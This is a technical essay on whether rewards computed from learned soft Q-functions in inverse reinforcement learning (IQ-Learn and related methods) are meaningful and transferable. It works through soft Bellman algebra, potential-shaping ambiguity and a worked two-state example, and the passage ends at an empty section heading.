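# Whether rewards read off learned soft Q-functions are meaningful and transferable

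## How a reward is read off a soft Q-function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a record of someone's behaviour, the reward that the behaviour was serving. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward, which is a number for each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. The inverse problem matters most for tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, also mentions labour economists who study how workers choose between job offers, and health economists who study how physicians trade risk against benefit.

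Some recent methods, the best known of which is IQ-Learn, learn a single function, the soft Q-function, from the expert's behaviour and then compute a reward from it with one line of algebra. Researchers disagree about how meaningful and transferable that reward is, and the disagreement is easier to follow after seeing the algebra.

### The agent and its environment

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law P, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition law, also called the environment's dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.5 the next step's reward counts half as much as this step's, and the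 one after that a quarter as much. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards.

It is hard to infer a reward from an agent that optimises perfectly. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, such an agent typically uses one action per state, so its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Worse, a constant reward makes every action optimal and therefore fits any behaviour. Human demonstrators also make mistakes, which a model of a perfect agent cannot account for.

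The standard fix is to give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s). The entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and log 2, about 0.69, for one that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. Gleave and Toyer treat the bonus as a way to model an imperfect expert, with good actions likely, bad ones occurring as occasional random errors, and no demonstration impossible. Economists reached the same model from a different starting point. Their agent doesn't value randomness, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. Kang proves that the two models, with suitably scaled shocks, produce identical choice probabilities and values, so no record of states and actions, however long, could distinguish them.

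### The soft Bellman equation, forwards and backwards

The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, counting both rewards and the entropy bonuses of later steps. The weight on entropy is 1 here. A larger weight makes the agent's action probabilities more uniform, and a weight near zero makes the agent nearly a perfect optimiser.

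In any one state the agent has a small problem to solve: choose action probabilities that maximise the average Q plus the entropy. Setting up the maximisation with a Lagrange multiplier, so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the softmax rule

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b),

and substituting this back gives the value of the state,

V_Q(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

This soft value is a smoothed maximum, which is at least the largest Q in the state and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Taking logs of the softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V_Q(s), so the difference in log-probability between two actions in the same state equals the difference in their Q-values. The expert's action frequencies therefore show how strongly it prefers one action to another, which the perfect optimiser's behaviour did not.

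What remains is to tie Q to the reward. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_Q(s')],

with the expectation over next states drawn from P. This is the soft Bellman equation. For a given reward and given dynamics, exactly one Q satisfies it. The reason is that feeding any two candidate Q-functions through the right-hand side shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ, so repeated application drives every starting guess to the same place.

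Someone who has Q and wants r can simply move a term across:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V_Q(s')].

The recovered reward comes from rearranging the soft Bellman equation. As Kang notes, any Q defines a reward under which that Q satisfies the equation by construction. For example, with two actions per state and γ = 0.5, a Q of zero everywhere gives a reward of −0.35 everywhere, and an agent with this constant reward chooses at random, as the constant Q implies. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves that each Q corresponds to exactly one reward, and vice versa. So when the dynamics are known, the inversion neither adds nor loses information, and any error in the reward comes from an error in Q.

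IQ-Learn, the method in that paper, uses the correspondence to avoid learning a reward during training. Earlier methods typically trained a reward and a policy against each other, which tends to be unstable. Garg and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of Q and maximise one objective, which is the average of r_Q over the expert's state-action pairs, minus (1 − γ) times the average soft value of the starting states, minus a penalty that keeps the rewards small. The starting-state term stops Q from rising everywhere. When the actions are discrete, the policy needs no separate training because it is the softmax of Q. For continuous actions, the sum inside the soft value becomes intractable, so they train a second network to approximate that softmax. The reward is computed only after training, when their Algorithm 2 derives the policy from the finished Q and calculates the reward for a given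 state, action and next state by subtraction.

That last computation uses one next state where the formula above averages over all of them:

r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γ V_Q(s').

This is the transition form. It is more practical than the averaged form because it requires one observed step, rather than a model of P or many samples from the same state and action. Averaged over next states, the transition form equals r_Q(s,a). The two forms are identical in a deterministic environment, where each action has one possible outcome.

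### A world with two states

All of this can be checked by hand in a small example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "stay", which keeps the state, and "switch", which changes it. Either action earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.5 and the entropy weight is 1. With the state-action pairs in the order (0,stay), (0,switch), (1,stay), (1,switch), the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 1).

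Both states offer the same two destinations, and the only difference between them is the extra 1 that state 1 pays on the spot. So V(1) = V(0) + 1. Putting that into the soft value of state 0,

V(0) = log(exp(0.5 V(0)) + exp(0.5 V(0) + 0.5)) = 0.5 V(0) + log(1 + e^0.5),

which solves to V(0) = 2 log(1 + e^0.5), about 1.95, and V(1) is about 2.95. Iterating the soft Bellman equation from zero gets there too: the estimates for state 0 run 0.69, 1.32, 1.63, 1.79, with the remaining error halving each time.

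These values are high for a world where the most reward anyone can collect is 2, by staying in state 1 forever. They include an entropy bonus for unpredictability. Of the 1.95 in state 0, only about 0.62 is expected reward, and the other 1.33 is the bonus. So a soft value doesn't estimate how much reward the expert will earn.

Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, or about (0.97, 1.47, 2.47, 1.97). In each state, the action that leads to state 1 has a Q-value 0.5 higher than the other, so the expert picks it with probability e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.62. The table uses three decimals to limit rounding error in the last column's subtraction.

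| State, action | Next state | Q | Expert's probability | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | 0 | 0.974 | 0.38 | 0.974 − 0.5 × 1.948 = 0 |
| 0, switch | 1 | 1.474 | 0.62 | 1.474 − 0.5 × 2.948 = 0 |
| 1, stay | 1 | 2.474 | 0.62 | 2.474 − 0.5 × 2.948 = 1 |
| 1, switch | 0 | 1.974 | 0.38 | 1.974 − 0.5 × 1.948 = 1 |

The recovered reward, (0, 0, 1, 1), is exactly right, but only because the Q in the table was computed from the true reward and the inversion undid that calculation. A learner has only a record of the expert, not this Q. Even from an unlimited record, it could learn at most the 0.62 probability in each state and the dynamics. Those probabilities fix the gap between the two Q-values at 0.5 in each state, but they leave the level of Q in each state open.

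Subtracting 1.95 from both Q-values in state 0 and 2.95 from both in state 1 gives (−0.97, −0.47, −0.47, −0.97). The gaps between actions within each state are unchanged, so the softmax policy is the same and fits the expert's behaviour equally well. But both soft values are now zero, which leaves no next-state value to subtract, so the recovered reward equals the new Q. All four rewards are wrong. For example, switching out of state 1 and staying in state 0 both get −0.97, although their true rewards are 1 and 0.

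*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into expert-like actions step by step. It trains a Q-function whose slope with respect to the action matches the slope of the policy's log-probability. Adding an amount that depends only on the state leaves these slopes unchanged, so a second stage infers a state-dependent offset and corrects Q and V with it. A third stage then computes the reward from the soft Bellman equation, using the same subtraction as IQ-Learn, and the result depends heavily on whether the offset is right.

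When transitions are random, the transition form can assign individual transitions rewards that differ from the true ones. The two-state world doesn't show this because it is deterministic. Suppose the soft values are still 1.95 and 2.95, but an action with a true reward of 0 leads to either state with equal probability. Its Q is half the average soft value, 1.22. The transition form then returns 0.25 when the agent lands in state 0 and −0.25 when it lands in state 1, so the state with the lower soft value gets the higher reward. The average is still 0, which matches the true reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change S'-redistribution: it moves reward between the possible next states and keeps the expected reward of each state and action fixed. In a noisy environment,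 a plot of individual transition rewards against true ones should therefore show some scatter even with a perfect Q.

### What "meaningful" might mean

Garg and colleagues claim that their method yields "a meaningful reward that may be used for inverse reinforcement learning". "Meaningful" could refer to at least three different tests, and a reward can pass one while failing another.

The most literal test is **numerical agreement**, which checks whether the recovered rewards match the true ones, either exactly or up to a constant or a change of scale. This requires knowing the true reward, so in practice the test is run in simulators, where researchers usually report a correlation. **Retraining** tests whether the recovered reward is useful by training a new learner on it in the same environment and comparing the resulting policy with the expert's. **Transfer** repeats this after the dynamics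 have changed, but compares the learner's policy with the one the true reward would produce under the new dynamics, since the expert's old behaviour may no longer be sensible there.

The shifted reward from the two-state world, (−0.97, −0.47, −0.47, −0.97), fails the test of numerical agreement but passes the retraining test. An entropy-regularised agent that optimises it in the same world, with the same discount, chooses the state-1 destination with probability 0.62, just like the expert. The shifted reward is therefore good enough for someone who only wants to copy the expert. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity about the reward does no harm when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended application, so how much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the application.

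Recovering the specific reward matters more for transfer. Cao and colleagues distinguish learning a reward to imitate agents in their current environment from learning one to predict what they will do in another, and think the second purpose often requires the specific reward. Their argument comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the response to a new policy. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their own recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which they write prevents "trivial use on reward transfer settings".

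The documentation of econirl, a software package that implements IQ-Learn alongside several economists' estimators, makes a similar distinction. It recommends IQ-Learn for learning an imitation policy with a reward diagnostic, and advises against using it to predict behaviour under changed conditions. It also reports that the recovery of reward, value and Q failed the package's checks in every configuration tested. These results come from one implementation on its own test problems, so they are a reason for caution rather than proof that the method fails, but they are in tension with the high correlations in the IQ-Learn paper.

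There are three positions on what the recovered reward is. Garg and colleagues hold that it is the expert's reward in the sense that matters, because their objective has a single optimum (a saddle point) that solves the inverse problem they started from. The opposing view is that behaviour determines only a family of rewards, related by potential shaping, and that a method returns one member of that family. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets out this view and shows how a normalisation selects the member. The third position is that the true reward can be recovered under slightly stronger assumptions, for instance that the analyst already knows the reward of one action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds an estimator on a broad class of such assumptions.

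## The case that the recovered reward is the expert's

IQ-Learn learns a Q-function where older methods learned a reward, so its defenders must first show that this substitution is harmless. Garg and colleagues do this with a short linear algebra argument, then prove that searching over Q-functions gives the same solution as searching over rewards. The argument is sound, but it does not show that the recovered reward is the expert's.

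### Why nothing is lost by learning Q

Fix a policy π and list the state-action pairs in some order, so that Q, r and log π become vectors. Let P^π be the matrix whose entry in row (s,a) and column (s',a') is the probability that action a in state s leads to s' and that π then picks a'. The soft value of a state under π is the average of Q − log π over the policy's actions, so the recovered reward is

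r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π).

Subtracting log π from both sides gives

r − log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − log π),

where I is the identity matrix. The rows of P^π sum to 1 and γ is below 1, so the series I + γP^π + (γP^π)² + … converges, and its sum is the inverse of I − γP^π. Therefore

Q = log π + (I − γP^π)⁻¹(r − log π).

This is the paper's Lemma 3.2, which states that rewards and Q-functions correspond one-to-one for a fixed policy. The series adds up the discounted rewards and the unpredictability bonuses, −log π, along the path that π will follow, and the log π in front removes the bonus for the current action.

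The two-state world confirms this. With the expert's probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, r − log π is (0.974, 0.474, 1.474, 1.974). Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives (1.948, 1.948, 2.948, 2.948), which are the two soft values, each listed once per action. Adding log π back gives (0.974, 1.474, 2.474, 1.974), which matches the Q computed earlier from the soft Bellman equation.

In IQ-Learn, the policy is the softmax of Q, so it changes whenever Q does. A companion lemma covers this case with the same contraction argument that shows the soft Bellman equation has a single solution. Another lemma shows that the softmax policy of any Q is optimal for the reward computed from that Q. By contrast, a method that trains the reward and policy as separate networks can stop with a policy that isn't optimal for its own reward. The proofs assume a correct value for every next state, but *LS-IQ* (2023)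 argues that IQ-Learn mishandles the states that end an episode.

### One optimum, reached by either route

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that maximises, and the policy that minimises,

L(π, r) = E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

E_E[r] is the average reward over the expert's occupancy ρ_E, the discounted frequency with which the expert visits each state-action pair. E_π[r] is the same average for the learner's policy π, H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, and ψ is the penalty. For a given reward, the minimisation finds the policy with the highest reward plus entropy. The maximisation then finds the reward under which the expert compares best with that policy, once the penalty is subtracted.

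Proposition 3.1 states that L is convex in the learner's occupancy and concave in the reward. If the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, L has exactly one saddle point, a pair (π*, r*) at which changing the policy cannot lower L and changing the reward cannot raise it.

Garg and colleagues then replace r in L with the reward computed from Q. For each policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so the maximum over Q equals the maximum over r. Proposition 3.4 uses this to show that the rewritten problem also has a single saddle point, and that the reward there is r*. By Proposition 3.5, the minimising policy for a given Q is its softmax, which leaves only a maximisation over Q. Proposition 3.6 shows that the resulting objective is concave in Q. The soft value is convex in Q, so the recovered reward, which subtracts it,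 is concave, and the remaining steps preserve concavity. Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global when Q is a table, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network.

The simple version of the proof requires the penalised reward to increase with the reward. With the squared penalty, the penalised reward is r − r²/(4α), where a larger α means a weaker penalty, and it increases only until r = 2α. An appendix shows that any optimum must lie on the increasing part, so there is still a single saddle point, although the authors concede that the objective is "not so well-behaved everywhere".

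The strongest form of the case is that IQ-Learn solves the same problem as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with the same penalty, so anyone who accepts that method's reward has to accept IQ-Learn's too. This is convincing as an argument that the two methods are equivalent.

*DO-IQS* (2025), which adapts IQ-Learn to problems about when to stop, describes it as recovering the Q-function behind the expert's behaviour, "which in turn gives both a reward function" and a policy. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) makes a stronger claim for a different algorithm, which assumes that the expert's action probabilities are a softmax of its Q-values. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and solves for each action's reward in terms of the other actions in the same state. The result reproduces the expert's action probabilities exactly, and the paper infers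 that the method can "recover the true reward function".

Matching the expert's action probabilities exactly doesn't show that the recovered reward is the expert's, even at the last decision of a task, where Q is just the reward. If the expert chooses each of two final actions half the time, rewards of 0 and 0 explain this, and so do rewards of 5 and 5.

### Agreement with the classical method

Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a gridworld small enough to give every state its own table entry. For the classical method, they used the implementation in Lu's (2017) public collection, *irl imitation*. It starts from a guessed reward, computes soft values and action probabilities in a backward pass, improves the reward in a forward pass, and repeats. They wrote IQ-Learn as a small change to ordinary value iteration, so it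 needs no backward pass. They report that it recovered "very similar rewards" more than three times as fast.

The comparison shows that the search over Q works in practice and saves computation. It is harder to tell how far the speed advantage generalises, since Garg and colleagues don't state the grid's settings. One example run in the code's instructions, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *irl-imitation*, uses a 10-by-10 grid, a discount factor of 0.8 and 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. Garg and colleagues show the two sets of rewards in a figure but give no number for how closely they match.

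Agreement between these two methods is much weaker evidence that either reward is the expert's. Both evaluate a candidate reward by the behaviour it produces, so each can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour only by how it breaks ties. In the two-state world, two methods could agree perfectly by both returning the shifted reward.

Garg and colleagues also visualize the reward that IQ-Learn recovers from 30 demonstrations on a grid with five actions, and they report high correlations with the true reward in several simulators. The claim that the recovered reward is the expert's depends on these comparisons with the true reward, because agreement with the classical method can't establish it.

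### Where the uniqueness comes from

The one-to-one map gives each Q a single reward, but it doesn't follow that the expert's data determine a single Q. Removing the penalty from the objective makes the gap visible. What remains is the expert's average recovered reward minus the starting-state term. Along the expert's path, the discounted soft values cancel in pairs until only the first is left, so the starting-state term equals the expert's average of V_Q(s) − γV_Q(s'). Subtracting it leaves

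E_E[Q(s,a) − V_Q(s)] = E_E[log π_Q(a|s)],

where π_Q is the softmax policy of Q. This is the average log-probability that the learned policy assigns to the expert's actions. It is the same quantity that behavioural cloning maximises, and behavioural cloning is plain supervised imitation that recovers no reward at all. It depends on Q only through the policy, so in the two-state world the true Q and the shifted Q both score −0.66, and no other Q scores higher.

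So the penalty alone determines which reward is selected. Kang reaches this conclusion about IQ-Learn and calls the selection "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification of the ground-truth reward". The proofs of Garg and colleagues are consistent with this, because Proposition 3.1 assumes a strongly convex penalty.

Not every penalty they propose meets that condition. One is zero when every reward lies between −R and R and infinite otherwise, so it is convex but not strongly convex. With R = 1, it allows both the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) and the shifted one. Each forms a saddle point with the expert's policy, since that policy is optimal for both rewards and no permitted reward raises the objective. The saddle point is therefore not unique, and the objective gives no reason to choose the true reward over the shifted one.

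The squared penalty breaks the tie by favouring the reward with the smaller average square over the expert's data. That average is about 0.50 for the shifted reward, wherever the expert starts. For the true reward it equals the discounted share of time spent in state 1, which is 0.31 if the expert always starts in state 0 and 0.81 if it always starts in state 1. The penalised objective is therefore higher for the true reward in the first case and for the shifted reward in the second, even though the expert's reward is the same in both.

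Neither of these two rewards is the one IQ-Learn would converge to, because the penalty trades some fit to the expert for smaller rewards. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the policy at the saddle point stays close to the expert's but may not equal it. They also show that different penalties have different saddle points, where the reward is a different function of how the learner's occupancy compares with the expert's.

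One experiment varied the penalty on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using a single demonstration and ten runs per penalty. Three of the penalties produced policies that scored about equally well, and a fourth did worse. The similar scores are reassuring for imitation, but we can't tell from them which of the resulting rewards was the expert's.

A defender could reply that every inverse method needs some way to break ties, and that small rewards are a sensible default. This is a good reply if the goal is imitation. To show that the reward is the expert's, the defender would also need a reason to expect the expert's reward to be small on average over the states the expert visits. Garg and colleagues don't offer one. They introduce their penalties as ways to get convenient properties, namely rewards that are bounded, smooth or small.

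### The limitation the authors state

The dependence on the dynamics that Garg and colleagues acknowledge would be a problem even if Q were exactly right. Suppose "switch" breaks in state 0 and now leaves the agent where it is. Applying the transition form to the correct old Q gives a reward of 1.474 − 0.5 × 1.948 = 0.5 for the broken switch and 0 for staying. Both actions now do the same thing and have a true reward of 0. But the old Q-value for switching still includes the benefit of reaching state 1, so a learner trained on these rewards would choose the broken switch 62% of the time, when it should be indifferent.

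For future work, they suggest training a separate reward model from the finished Q, which would make the reward explicit. That would solve the problem in this example, because a model trained before the switch broke would have stored (0, 0, 1, 1), which is still correct afterwards.

The third stage of Chen and colleagues' method is close to this proposal. After the subtraction, they clip extreme values, rescale the result, and train a network to predict it from the state and action alone. Apart from the effect of clipping, a network trained this way with squared error learns the average over next states, so it also removes the transition form's scatter in random environments.

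However, the network can only store the reward that Q implies. If it were trained on the shifted Q, it would learn (−0.97, −0.47, −0.47, −0.97), and a learner using that reward would also choose the broken switch 62% of the time.

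## The case that only a family of rewards is recovered

In the two-state world, the expert has a 0.62 probability of picking the action that leads to state 1. The true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) explains this behaviour, and so does (−0.97, −0.47, −0.47, −0.97). Infinitely many other rewards explain it equally well, and a single formula generates the whole family.

### Potential shaping

The formula comes from work on a practical problem. Programmers often add small rewards as hints, for example by paying a robot for moving closer to its goal, and a careless hint can produce a robot that circles around collecting hints and never arrives. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of hint that can't do this. Take any function c that assigns a number to each state (the potential), and change the reward to

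r(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')].

This change is potential shaping. Along any path, the first step adds c(s₀) − γc(s₁) to the total discounted reward, the second adds γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except c(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the total by the same amount for every course of action from a given state, so the best course of action doesn't change.

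A short proof, which Kang gives in full, extends this to an agent that also earns entropy bonuses. Start from Q and add c(s) to every entry in state s. The soft value rises by the same amount, because

log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a) + c(s)) = V_Q(s) + c(s).

In the softmax, the factor exp c(s) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the policy doesn't change. The recovered reward becomes

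Q(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[V_Q(s') + c(s')] = r_Q(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')],

which is the old reward after potential shaping. Only one Q-function solves the soft Bellman equation for this new reward, and Q + c solves it, so the unchanged policy is optimal for the new reward as well.

In the two-state world, let c(0) = 0 and c(1) = −1. The reward for staying in state 0 does not change, and the reward for switching to state 1 changes by 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The reward for staying in state 1 changes by −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the reward for switching back to state 0 changes by −1. The reward becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The table gives two more members of the family, and the expert goes to state 1 with probability 0.62 under all four rewards.

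| c(0), c(1) | Reward | Soft value of state 0 | Soft value of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (true reward) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| 0, −1 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 0, 2 | (0, −1, 2, 3) | 1.95 | 4.95 |
| −1.95, −2.95 | (−0.97, −0.47, −0.47, −0.97) | 0 | 0 |

The reward (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) gives 0.5 for every action that ends in state 1 and 0 for the others. It is the true reward given one step early, with the discount applied. The reward (0, −1, 2, 3) gives the expert −1 for entering state 1, +2 for staying there and +3 for leaving. The expert still leaves only 38% of the time, because leaving gives up the later rewards for staying.

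The soft values differ too. State 1 is worth 1 more than state 0 under the true reward, 3 more under (0, −1, 2, 3), and the same as state 0 under the other two. The expert's choices in state 0 show only that switching is worth 0.5 more than staying, counting everything that follows each. They don't show how much of the 0.5 comes from the switch itself and how much from the destination. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of the inverse problem.

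In a task that never ends, a constant potential c(s) = k adds (1 − γ)k to every reward, so adding the same bonus to every step doesn't change behaviour. For tasks that can end, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the episode stops and no further reward arrives. The last step's reward then changes by k instead of (1 − γ)k. Adding the same bonus to every step of such a task can change behaviour, because a learner can collect more bonuses by keeping the episode going.

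### Why no other reward fits

Shaping would be a minor nuisance if it were one ambiguity among many, or if some shaped rewards turned out not to fit. Neither is the case, and the proof needs only the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation. The softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q with the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

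If two rewards lead to the same policy, each satisfies this equation with its own soft value, V₁ or V₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the log π term and shows that the rewards differ by c(s) − γ E[c(s')], where c = V₁ − V₂. So two rewards share a soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving this for choice models in 2002, and Cao and colleagues with proving it for entropy-regularised agents.

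Cao and colleagues also show that for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with v as its soft value. An observer who knows the expert's policy perfectly therefore can't tell from the policy alone how valuable the expert finds each state.

They also give an intuitive counting argument. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state, which leaves n numbers free. In the two-state world, the reward has four numbers, the policy provides two, and the remaining two are c(0) and c(1). The share left free is 1/k, which is a half with two actions and a fifth with the five actions of the gridworld on which Garg and colleagues visualised their recovered reward.

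The family is small compared with the set of rewards consistent with a perfect optimiser's behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that, for fixed dynamics, some rewards share an ordinary optimal policy without being related by shaping. For example, doubling the true reward in the two-state world doesn't change what a perfect optimiser does, but it would make the soft-optimal expert head for state 1 with probability 0.73 instead of 0.62. The expert's behaviour therefore rules out the doubled reward.

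That advantage depends on knowing the entropy weight. Doubling the reward and the weight together doubles Q and leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know the weight can't tell an expert with strong preferences and a strong taste for randomness from one in whom both are weaker. The two-state example removes this ambiguity by assuming a weight of 1.

### Large state spaces and places the expert can't reach

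Cao and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot's joint angles and motor torques vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to Borel spaces, a general class that includes continuous state and action spaces. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps without discounting, so the potential may change from step to step and must be zero after the last one. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes in places that a soft-optimal agent reaches with probability zero.

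The places a soft-optimal agent never reaches are the same for every reward. The softmax gives every action some probability, so however bad the rewards are, the agent misses only regions that no sequence of actions leads to. If the two-state world had a third state that neither action could reach, its reward could be a million or minus a million without affecting the record. Someone who knew the expert's policy everywhere, including in the unreachable state, would face only the ambiguity from shaping. Skalse and colleagues had already shown the same for finite environments.

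Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Their main result is that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But they measure the error in each direction by how sharply the training loss curves there, and they also prove that the loss is completely flat in exactly the directions that shape the reward or change it in unreachable places. Errors in those directions therefore count as zero. The guarantee means that more demonstrations help with imitation, but it doesn't help to find the expert's own reward within the family unless the features are too limited to express any shaping.

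### The logarithm of the policy is a valid reward

Setting the soft value to zero in the formula for r gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The log of the expert's action probabilities is therefore always in the family, whatever the expert's goal was. In the two-state world this reward is (−0.97, −0.47, −0.47, −0.97), and adding 0.97 to each entry gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

It is easy to see why a learner with this reward would copy the expert. In each state, its average reward plus its entropy bonus is

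Σ_a π(a|s) log π_E(a|s) − Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is zero when the learner's probabilities match the expert's and negative otherwise. The learner can reach the maximum of zero in every state, so it has no reason to prefer one state to another or to plan ahead.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the myopic reward. Under the true reward, the expert values being in state 1 and plans to get there, whereas under the myopic reward it doesn't care about the future and just likes the actions that happen to lead to state 1. The myopic reward also fits the expert's behavior for any discount factor, because discounting a future worth zero makes no difference. So if the reward can be any function of state and action, we can't even tell from the record how far ahead the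 expert looks.

Cao and colleagues argue that many inverse methods tacitly treat the expert as myopic, because they assume that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. Since the soft value can be chosen freely, this assumption is consistent with the behaviour of an expert who plans, but it selects a different reward from the family.

Taking the logarithm of a cloned policy therefore gives a valid reward without any inverse reinforcement learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is the same optimisation problem as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with rewards restricted to log-policies. The result holds for finite or unlimited demonstrations, and for stochastic or deterministic environments. Reproducing the expert's behaviour is thus little evidence that a recovered reward is meaningful, because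 the logarithm of a cloned policy would do the same.

### What IQ-Learn's objective can't distinguish

Without its penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is the average log-probability of the expert's actions, so it has the same value for every member of the family. Kang confirms this by adding an arbitrary c(s) to Q and working out how the objective's other two terms change.

The average reward changes by the expert's average of c(s) − γc(s'). This average weights step t by (1 − γ)γ^t, so the weights sum to 1. The terms cancel in pairs, as they do along a single path, leaving (1 − γ) times the average of c over the starting states. The starting-state term subtracts (1 − γ) times the average soft value of those states. Every soft value rises by c(s), so the change in this term cancels the change in average reward for every bounded c.

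In the two-state example, suppose the expert always starts in state 1, and let c(0) = 0 and c(1) = −1 again. The expert spends 0.07 of its discounted time staying in state 0, 0.12 switching out of it, 0.50 staying in state 1 and 0.31 switching out of it. Shaping changes the rewards for these four moves by 0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so the average reward falls by 0.50. The soft value of the starting state falls from 2.95 to 1.95. Half of that value is subtracted from the average reward, so the two changes cancel.

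Collecting more demonstrations doesn't change this. When IQ-Learn uses the transition form, the cancellation happens separately along each recorded path, however few there are. The only term left over comes from where the recording stops, and it is proportional to γ^T for a path of T steps.

That leaves the choice to the penalty, which can favour a wrong reward whichever state the expert starts in. For the wrong reward (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), the average squared reward over the expert's data is 0.25 times the probability of heading for state 1, or about 0.16. For the true reward it is 0.31 or 0.81, depending on the starting state, so the objective is higher for the wrong reward in both cases, whatever the strength of the penalty. Kang considers this kind of selection materially weaker than the economists' approach, which fixes c by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known.

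### Rewards that depend on the next state

The ambiguity is larger when the reward can depend on the next state, as in the transition form. The soft Bellman equation contains only the average reward over next states, so even the exact Q-function determines only that average. Skalse and colleagues prove that the soft Q-function determines the reward only up to S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards of individual next states but keeps their average the same. This redistribution also makes the transition form's rewards vary with the next state. Knowing only the policy adds ambiguity from potential shaping, and knowing only trajectories also leaves the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined.

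If an action with a true reward of 0 leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 100 for arriving in one and −100 for arriving in the other gives the same Q-function as the true reward. Redistribution also allows any reward on a transition that can't happen. The two-state world has eight combinations of state, action and next state, and four of them never occur. One of the four is the broken switch that leaves the agent in state 0, so no record of the expert in the original world could be used to correct the 0.5 that the transition form assigns to it.

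Researchers disagree about whether this extra ambiguity matters. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and action, arguing that a next-state reward adds no generality in a fixed environment because replacing it with its average leaves everything else the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this restriction hides important structure. Cao and colleagues' argument is correct for a fixed environment but fails when the transition probabilities change. If the probability that the action above leads to the state with reward 100 becomes 0.6, the action's average reward becomes 20, while the true reward is still 0. Skalse and colleagues use this freedom to prove that no method that learns only from behaviour can guarantee transfer for rewards that depend on the next state.

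The averaged form, r_Q(s,a), doesn't have this problem because it assigns one number to each state and action, which leaves nothing to redistribute. Averaging removes only this ambiguity, and we are still free to choose c.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

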